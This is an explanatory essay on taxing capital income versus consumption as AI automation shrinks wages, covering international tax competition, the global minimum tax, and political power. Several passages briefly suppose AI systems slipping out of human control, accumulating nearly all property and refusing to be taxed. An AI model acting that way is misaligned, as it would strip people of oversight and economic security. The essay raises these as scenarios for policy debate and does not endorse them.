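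The consumption tax takes a fifth of the saver's money whenever the saver spends it, so it has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 percent levy on all existing wealth. A government that imposed that levy openly would face accusations of expropriation, but a consumption tax collects it gradually, as people spend their wealth. The rate has to stay constant, though, because, as Trammell and Patel point out, the rich will spend sooner if they expect it to rise and wait if they expect it to fall.

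A flat consumption tax can redistribute a great deal if the government pays the revenue out equally. Suppose one person owns everything, another owns nothing, and together they can consume 100. A 100 percent tax added to prices leaves the owner with 75 and the other person with 25. At 900 percent, the split is 55 to 45. In Korinek and Lockwood's model of an economy without labor, raising the rate further brings the two as close to equality as the government likes, with no loss of output. In practice, people would evade such a tax, trade informally or produce more at home. Once the rate reaches its practical limit, Korinek and Lockwood accept a tax on the normal return to capital as a supplement. For comparison, they calculate that a flat consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5 percent to replace all current American taxes.

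Their proof that everyone can gain from replacing a capital income tax with a consumption tax also depends on the generous assumptions that all savers respond to returns in the same way, nobody's earning power changes over time, and anyone can borrow. Someone who cannot borrow or save gains nothing from untaxed returns but still pays more for purchases.

### When owners do not spend

A consumption tax collects nothing from profits while owners keep reinvesting them. If people spend only a tenth of output, a 25 percent tax raises about 2 percent of output, no more than the wage tax. The government can wait for owners to spend more, or borrow against the tax it will collect when they do. Waiting fails if that spending never happens, perhaps because a few owners already have all they want, or because AI systems run companies and put every surplus into data centers and power plants.

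For that situation Korinek and Lockwood treat AI capital like a growing tree and ask how much of it to harvest each year. The government takes a fraction τ of the capital, including the year's growth, and people live on what it takes. The rest grows again. Suppose people value satisfaction next year at β times satisfaction this year, with β around 0.96, and satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption. Their total satisfaction then depends on τ through

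ln τ / (1 − β) + β·ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)²

The first term rises with τ because people get a larger share every year. The second falls because taking more leaves less capital to grow. The sum is highest when τ equals 1 − β, the rate at which people discount the future, which is about 4 percent.

This levy is heavier than it sounds because it applies to the whole capital stock. If capital grows from 100 to 120 over a year, a 4 percent levy takes 4.8, almost a quarter of the gain. The 4 percent rate also depends on assuming logarithmic utility. If people care more about evening out consumption over time, rapid growth is a reason to take more now, because they will be rich later anyway. With one standard set of numbers, the best rate is about 11 percent, which would take more than half of the same gain. The 4 percent rate is best read as an illustration of the trade-off.

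Korinek and Lockwood judge the popular AI taxes by whether they fall on consumption or on capital.

| Proposal | While people consume most output | Once AI systems absorb much of it |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on tokens, robot services and digital services | Useful on sales to consumers, with business use exempt | Miss most of the output |
| Taxes on computing power and robots | A fallback if consumption taxes reach their limit | Useful on machines that AI systems own |
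| Public investment funds | Useful, ideally from before wages collapse | A possible basis for sharing later gains |

Under this scheme, a household would pay tax on its chatbot, but a laboratory using the same model to design drugs would not. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing computing power now to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Korinek is an unpaid member of an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

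They favor public funds that own shares in AI companies because the returns would rise and fall with AI's success. If AI transforms the economy, the public would share in the profits without a tax that discourages investment. However, a government that buys shares at market prices pays for whatever boom investors already expect, and it needs tax revenue or debt to buy them.

### Equal spending or equal ownership

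Trammell and Patel conceded part of the argument within a week, in a note added on January 3, 2026. They accept that a flat consumption tax with equal payments causes no inefficiency in an economy where output is proportional to capital. They make an exception for the case where large investors earn higher returns, because any redistribution then moves money to people who invest it less well.

Their remaining objection is that a flat consumption tax doesn't stop ownership from concentrating. It cuts what every fortune can buy by the same proportion, so a family whose wealth grows at 6 percent still pulls ahead of one whose wealth grows at 4 percent, and in the long run a few families own nearly all capital. Korinek and Lockwood suggest a progressive version, which would tax the difference between a person's income and net saving at rising rates. That would narrow the gap in living standards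 further, but a billionaire who reinvests everything would still pay nothing while doing so and would keep control of the companies.

The choice depends on what the tax is for. If owners spend enough, a consumption tax can pay to house and feed people who cannot earn, and it slows growth less than a capital tax. But a government has to redistribute the capital itself to keep a small group from owning the economy and using that power to end the payments. Public investment funds would only partly do this, because the government would hold the shares. Giving every citizen a personal stake, which Korinek and Lockwood also discuss, comes closer to what Trammell and Patel want.

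### How far the labor share would fall

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that the capital share may rise but doubts that it would approach 100 percent. Unless machines replace people perfectly, capital would have to grow without limit for that to happen. Investors will keep adding capital only while one more machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. AI hardware becomes obsolete quickly, and if it loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want a 3 percent return, every additional machine must earn at least 33 percent a year, however many already exist. If additional machines earn less than that, capital stops growing and its share of income might settle at 70 or 80 percent.

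The calculation is open to dispute, since the progress that makes an old chip worthless also makes a new one better value. The exact endpoint matters less for taxes than for theory. If capital's share of output were 80 percent, a 50 percent wage tax would raise 10 percent of output, well short of the share American governments collect now, although the dollar amount could be larger if output had tripled.

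Ben Thompson makes a different case for labor in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. Farming employed 81 percent of Americans in 1810 and employs about 1 percent today, and people found new work that paid better. Thompson expects people to keep wanting art, company and entertainment from other people because machines cannot be human.

Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, shows that this argument is stronger than most economic models imply. Suppose machine-made goods can give a person at most ten units of satisfaction and human performances at most one. Once machine-made goods are abundant enough, having more of them adds almost no satisfaction, so people spend nearly all their money on performances. The labor share then rises toward 1.

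Trammell still expects the labor share to fall, because watching a human performer takes time and machines will offer increasingly appealing ways to spend an evening. Machines will also keep inventing products, so people may never have all they want of what machines make. Coca-Cola's original drink made up over half of American soda sales in 1940 but makes up less than a fifth today, because other companies developed alternatives. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6 percent of American output. Trammell concedes that a taste for human work will probably slow the decline. A few star entertainers could also keep the labor share above zero, but that would be little help to anyone else looking for a job.

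### Who ends up paying a capital tax

Albrecht's more damaging objection is that workers may bear the tax. If savers require a certain after-tax return, they will invest less until the pre-tax return rises enough to provide it. Wages then fall along with the capital stock, as in Korinek and Stiglitz's model. A global agreement would stop owners from moving capital abroad, but not from spending their money instead of investing it.

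Suppose an economy has output of 100, split equally between wages and capital income, and savers require the same after-tax return as before. Under the production function from Korinek and Stiglitz's numerical example, a 20 percent tax on capital income eventually shrinks the capital stock by 36 percent and output to 80. Wages fall from 50 to 40 and the tax raises 8, so workers lose even if they receive all the revenue. If the revenue goes to people without jobs, those still working in effect pay for it, while owners earn the same after-tax return on each dollar they invest.

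Savers are probably less rigid than the example assumes, and capital takes years to shrink, but the example is still a strong reason to prefer a consumption tax while wages matter. Once hardly anyone earns a wage, a capital tax can do little harm by lowering wages, and its drawback is the slower growth that Trammell and Patel already accept. In a later essay, Trammell defends their forecast for the labor share but does not discuss who pays the tax.

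### If people no longer control the machines

Thompson also doubts that the scenario makes sense. He finds it odd that such powerful AI would remain under human control and the property laws of 2025. He also argues that if robots can do everything, everyone can have everything, and it hardly matters who owns the robots. This argument is incomplete, because a person with no income cannot buy even a cheap meal. Mowshowitz makes this point in *Dos Capital*, in reply to the investor Garry Tan, who had argued for leaving the problem to open markets.

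Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, thinks Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows easily from their assumptions but that the assumptions are unlikely to hold. He says the conclusion requires that people remain the main owners of capital and make sensible decisions about it, and that governments respect property on any scale and can make owners pay taxes. If AI systems may own property, he expects them to accumulate nearly all of it. If people do stay in control, he sees no great harm in some of them owning galaxies, since a very small tax would make everyone else rich, but he worries that wealth turns into power.

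He also objects that consumption taxes fall on people but not on AI systems, which would help those systems accumulate capital faster. Korinek and Lockwood's harvesting levy is meant for that situation, but it may come too late. Commenting on an earlier draft in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) asks why an AI beyond human control would let anyone tax it.

Matthew Weinzierl, an economist at Harvard Business School, is less worried about a future in which people remain in charge. He notes that most rich countries already tax both consumption and capital, and he thinks losing some investment would hardly matter amid such abundance. He adds that taxing owners helps people see the economic system as legitimate, a benefit that standard tax models leave out. Korinek and Lockwood concede in their final version that existing systems might adapt fairly well. American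 tax breaks for retirement saving already make the income tax resemble a consumption tax, and a corporate tax could become the harvesting levy if it stopped exempting most of the normal return.

Weinzierl is less confident about how to spend the money. He suspects that equal payments to everyone would do too little for people who have lost their occupations, and he would rather subsidize work, including work that the market does not reward. Korinek and Lockwood cite research by Korinek and Megan Juelfs that supports tying payments to work only if work brings benefits, such as social ties or a structure to the day, that people overlook when deciding whether to work.

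## Whether a democracy could impose the tax and collect it

A tax on capital raises money only if the capital, or at least its owner, stays where the government can tax them. Capital mobility is the ease with which owners can shift investment or profits to another country. It leads to tax competition, in which governments lower taxes to attract or keep capital. Trammell and Patel think mobility is probably the main reason governments tax capital income at lower rates than wages, and they expect automation to push the rates on capital income down further.

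### Why a small country gains little by taxing mobile capital

Diamond and Mirrlees, whose theorem also counts against robot taxes, argued in 1971 that a small open country should not tax the capital within its borders. In 1986 Roger Gordon reached the same result from weaker assumptions, and he explained the reasoning in *Can Capital Income Taxes Survive in Open Economies?* (Gordon, 1990).

Suppose investors can earn 5 percent after tax anywhere in the world, and a small country starts taxing capital income at 20 percent. Investors put their money elsewhere until capital in the country earns 6.25 percent before tax, which leaves them 5 percent after it. The loss falls on those who cannot leave, mainly workers. The same thing happened in the example of savers who insist on a fixed return, where the same tax cut wages from 50 to 40 and raised 8 in revenue. If the government had taken the 8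 directly from wages, workers would have kept 42. On this reasoning, a small country should tax labor and land directly and leave mobile capital untaxed, whatever other countries do.

That advice is of little use to a country whose people have no wages. Rent is also harder to tax than in Korinek and Stiglitz's model, which had no borders. Gordon points out that a country can safely tax extra profit only if the profit is tied to a place, like that from a mine. A firm whose extra profit comes from software can move and take the profit with it.

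A government can instead tax its residents on their income from anywhere in the world. An investor in Lyon then owes France the same whether her data center is in Marseille or Dubai, so she has no tax reason to move it. Gordon doubted that governments could enforce this, because they could not make foreign banks report what their customers earned. A saver could even borrow at home, deduct the interest and invest the money through a foreign bank, and the tax would then lose revenue. Gordon thought a single country such as Switzerland could undermine any agreement to share information.

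Twenty years later, as Trammell and Patel recount, the United States got Switzerland to abandon its banking secrecy by threatening a 30 percent tax on payments from America to banks that did not report their American customers. Enforcement was evidently less hopeless than Gordon feared, at least for a country whose market foreign banks needed, though the investor can still move to Dubai herself.

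A consumption tax depends on where the buyer lives. French value-added tax on a chatbot subscription is the same whether the model runs in France or Iceland, so a company cannot avoid it by moving its servers. This is an advantage over a tax on data centers, but a consumption tax reaches owners only in the countries where they spend. If the owners live in California, a French consumption tax mostly moves money from some French residents to others.

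### How automation loosens capital's ties

Owners usually move capital abroad by building replacements there as old equipment wears out, rather than by shipping the equipment itself. Trammell and Patel expect this to happen faster in an automated economy, because owners will have more to reinvest each year and rapid progress will make old machines obsolete sooner. Economists used to assume that capital lost 5 to 10 percent of its value a year, but Trammell and Patel cite an estimate of 30 percent for the graphics processors that run AI.

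Suppose two countries each have 100 units of capital. One raises its tax, and owners send all new investment to the other.

| Yearly growth of total capital | Yearly wear in the high-tax country | Time until the low-tax country has twice as much | Capital left in the high-tax country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | None | About 8 years | 100 |
| 100 percent | None | About 7 months | 100 |
| 5 percent | 30 percent | 1 year | 70 |

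If capital never wears out, the high-tax country keeps its 100 units and misses only the growth. If the capital wears out as fast as AI chips do, the country loses 30 units within a year, and a government that had raised its tax rate by a quarter would collect an eighth less than before. A real data center would shrink more slowly because its building and power lines outlast the chips.

Owners would rarely send every new dollar abroad. Today, when capital leaves a country, the capital that remains becomes scarcer and earns more, which also slows the outflow. Under full automation, the return would stay the same however much capital left, so even a small difference in tax would give owners a lasting reason to move capital abroad.

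Owners will also stop needing local workers. A company that builds a factory today needs people nearby who can run it, which rules out most places with few people or poor education. Companies could build robot factories in any of them. Trammell and Patel add that new technology may let owners run large amounts of capital in international waters or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction. Such sites would escape a tax levied where the capital is located, but governments could still tax the owners and customers where they live.

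For now, AI capital is less mobile than this suggests. A data center needs a lot of power and permission to build. Trammell and Patel mention that American firms are building data centers in the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states because of the oil, not the workforce. Capital can therefore do without local labor, but it still cannot go just anywhere. If the best foreign site would cost an operator $50 million a year more to run, a government could add almost that much in tax before the operator had reason to leave. Owners also need chips and a friendly state that will protect the site. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips in 2022, and as long as a few countries control the supply, a tax haven may need their consent to host many of them. Trammell and Patel do not deny such limits, but expect it to be a long time before natural resources seriously restrict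 where robot factories can go.

### Sharing out the profits of multinationals

A company can also move its profits on paper without moving its machines. Suppose its German subsidiary earns €100 million from an AI service and pays €90 million of that to an Irish subsidiary for the right to use the software. Germany can then tax only €10 million. Tax authorities are supposed to check that such internal prices are realistic, but nobody else buys the same software license, so they have little to compare the price with.

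Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, suggest dividing a company's worldwide profit among countries by a formula. If the formula used only sales, and a company made a tenth of its sales to customers in Germany, Germany could tax a tenth of the profit, regardless of what the company's subsidiaries charged one another. Sales would be harder for companies to manipulate than other measures. But Korinek and Stiglitz warn that the formula could disadvantage developing countries, whose people buy less. They also discuss closing tax havens, disclosing publicly who owns capital, and setting a global minimum corporate tax to prevent a race to the bottom.

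Korinek and Stiglitz fear that a few "superstar countries" will collect all the rents from AI while workers elsewhere lose their jobs. The government of a poor country would then have many people to support and little AI capital to tax. Korinek and Stiglitz would welcome a basic income for everyone in the world, but they acknowledge that sending transfers across borders is difficult. Displaced workers in poor countries also have no vote in the countries where the owners of AI capital live.

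Korinek and Stiglitz describe market power in AI as concentrated in the United States and China. An agreement between the two countries could therefore cover much of the capital before every small tax haven joined. But both governments share in the profits their companies earn abroad. Korinek and Stiglitz give this as a reason those governments may fail to police monopolies, and it is equally a reason they may fail to tax them.

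### The record of the 15 percent minimum tax

More than 135 states joined an agreement in 2021 that included a minimum tax on multinationals with revenue above €750 million, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, brokered the agreement, and Pillar Two is the official name for the part containing the minimum tax. If a tax haven taxes a subsidiary's profit at 5 percent, the parent company's home country can collect another 10 percent to reach the 15 percent minimum. If the home country doesn't, other countries where the group operates can. The haven can also collect the 10 percent itself, and it has little reason not to, since the company will pay it anyway.

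Gordon used a similar mechanism to explain why taxes on capital income had survived for so long. When American companies paid tax abroad, the United States subtracted it from what they owed at home. If the American rate was 35 percent, a country that charged these companies 10 percent could raise its rate to 35 without deterring them, because they would otherwise owe the other 25 percent to Washington. Gordon found that the credit could sustain taxes on capital income if one dominant investing country set the rate and others followed. The United States may have been that country for much of the postwar period, but by 1990 Gordon doubted that the arrangement would be enough.

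Tax havens have mostly gained under the minimum tax, but the revenue they keep does not support people who lose jobs in other countries. Ireland expects €5 billion from the tax next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). In *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, Speck (2026) notes that Guernsey's treasury lead told the Financial Times that fewer than 10 percent of multinationals were leaving the island because of the higher tax. Speck also asks whether governments will now compete through tax incentives instead of low rates.

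*MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax*, a study by OECD researchers, compares companies just above the tax's €750 million threshold with companies just below it, before and after the tax began in 2024. The two groups should otherwise be similar, so any difference that emerges between them is probably due to the tax. According to a news report carried by the American radio station WDEZ in July 2026, companies above the threshold paid higher effective tax rates, and there was only limited evidence that the tax affected investment or jobs. The OECD estimated that the tax increased revenue worldwide by €79 billion to €109 billion in its first year, or 2.4 to 3.4 percent of corporate tax receipts.

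That is good evidence that a low minimum rate can raise money without an immediate flight of capital, but weaker evidence about a high tax on AI companies, because a firm with revenue of €800 million is far smaller than the companies that build the largest data centers. The Cato Institute's *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points*, a libertarian critique, calls the finding about investment premature. That is fair after one year, since companies plan large projects well in advance. The worldwide gain of about $90 billion to $124 billion would also cover only around 2 percent of what Dynan and colleagues estimate it would cost to pay every American $15,000 a year.

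American companies now have different rules. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in January 2025, and his administration threatened to retaliate against countries that collected the extra tax. A year later, 147 countries and jurisdictions accepted a compromise. According to EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026), no country may apply the global top-up rules to American groups for fiscal years starting in 2026 or later, but a country can still charge an American subsidiary a domestic top-up on its local profits.

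The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, at 12.6 to 14 percent, but it applies to all of a company's foreign profits together. The FACT Coalition, which campaigns against tax avoidance, argues that this leaves companies more room to use havens. Suppose a company earns $100 million in a country that taxes profits at 30 percent and another $100 million in a haven that doesn't tax them. Its average rate is 15 percent, which meets the American minimum. Under the global rules it would owe about $15 million more on the haven profits, unless it qualified for an exemption. The American company avoids that bill only if the haven has not introduced a domestic top-up tax.

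The largest retreat from the minimum tax so far therefore followed pressure from a powerful government rather than capital flight. The exempted country is home to many of the leading AI companies. Governments plan to review the arrangement, and talks at the United Nations could produce other rules against profit shifting. *Biggest winners of UN move to make profit shifting obsolete oppose it*, from the campaign group Tax Justice Network, puts the potential gain at $394 billion and criticizes the European Union and Britain for opposing a change that would benefit them.

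Trammell and Patel expect cooperation to become harder still. The United States could threaten Swiss banks without much harm to itself because tax havens have small economies, and those economies are small because a country's output depends on its population. Robots would remove that limit. If the world's capital grew 100 percent a year, a country that started with 1 percent of it and attracted all new investment would have just over half after one year. At 5 percent growth, that would take about 14 years. Such a country might be strong enough to threaten anyone who tried to punish it. Trammell and Patel offer only what they call a tenuous hope that AI will help governments detect cheating and make credible promises to one another.

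### Whether rich people leave

When a government taxes residents on their worldwide wealth, the problem becomes people moving away rather than capital. After Spain brought back its wealth tax, every region except Madrid charged it, so a rich family could avoid it by moving there. *Wealth Tax Mobility and Tax Coordination* found that people responded about as strongly as earlier studies had found for income taxes. The regions they left lost six times as much in income tax as in wealth tax, because people who moved to avoid the wealth tax stopped paying income tax there too.

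Moving from Barcelona to Madrid is much easier than emigrating, so the Spanish figures probably overstate how many people would leave a whole country. Roosevelt Forward's *The Rich Don’t Flee, They Bluff* reports that the number of millionaires grew by 39 percent in Massachusetts and 47 percent in Washington State after tax increases there. These counts are weak evidence, because rising share prices turn people into millionaires whether or not others leave. The article also cites better evidence, a study of Scandinavian records that found only modest mobility.

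Governments can also make moving less worthwhile. Saez and Zucman, in *Final Response*, blame the decline of European wealth taxes mainly on governments that stopped trying to counter tax competition. European Union countries do not tax citizens who have moved abroad, so people can escape the tax by emigrating. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, and a European government could at least keep taxing rich emigrants for some years. The legal scholar Wei Cui goes further in *The Mirage of Mobile Capital* (Cui, 2023), arguing that the importance of mobile capital for international taxation may be largely an illusion. Yet if legislators believe a threat to leave, it can stop a tax from passing even if nobody would carry it out.

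### Votes without economic leverage

Trammell and Patel think that redistribution should become politically easier as income shifts to capital, provided that democracy lasts. Governments would no longer have to let people keep much of their earnings in order to encourage hard work and new businesses. Voters also tend to regard income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages. Both points weaken familiar arguments against high taxes, though Trammell and Patel accept elsewhere that such taxes would still reduce growth.

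Imposing and collecting the tax depends largely on democracy lasting. Trammell and Patel attribute the argument that it may not last to the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson and to the researcher Ben Garfinkel. The argument is that democracy spread because industrialization gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organize. Miners can strike and leave power stations without coal, but people without jobs cannot strike, so once AI takes away their economic power, they may lose their political power as well.

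Korinek and Stiglitz describe an earlier stage of the same problem. Industrial firms brought many workers together in one place, where they could form unions, and those unions narrowed pay differences. Service businesses are smaller, and workers now stay in their jobs for less time, which makes organizing harder. They also fear, as they did in 2017, that concentrated wealth will weaken support for redistribution when people need it most.

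Trammell and Patel reply that people can get power from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them. AI may give many people access to dangerous weapons, such as engineered viruses. Trammell and Patel don't want citizens to threaten mass murder, but they think a society could, with some imagination, give ordinary people enough power to demand a say but not enough to ruin the world. They compare this to physical fitness, which people used to get from work and now have to get at the gym. They don't say how a society would give people this power.

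A commenter who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how people could lose influence as AI takes over their roles, replied to Trammell and Patel's essay. Citizens keep some control of the state through elections, the possibility of revolt, and the state's reliance on human officials, soldiers and police officers. The commenter expects AI to weaken all of these at roughly the same time as the labor share falls. Threatening to release a virus would be a poor way to pressure a state that runs on machines, since a virus kills people but doesn't damage data centers. If the threat did work, it would give the state a reason to control its population more tightly, or even to want a smaller one.

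The objection is convincing about viruses but less decisive about elections, because a vote does not depend on whether the voter is useful to anyone. Pensioners in rich democracies produce little for the market, yet they defend their pensions very effectively by voting. But an election result takes effect only if officials and soldiers carry it out, and today these are people who expect to draw pensions themselves. A government that gives its orders to machines could ignore the result more easily. Laws that keep people in those jobs might therefore matter as much to the unemployed as the tax rate does.

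Citizens could also acquire a claim on capital while they still have bargaining power. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that companies receiving government aid or building on publicly funded research should give shares to a fund that everyone in the country owns. They consider this equivalent to a capital tax that exempts new investment, so it need not discourage anyone from investing. The fund would receive its share of the dividends wherever the companies put their data centers. A later government could still sell the shares or keep the dividends for itself.
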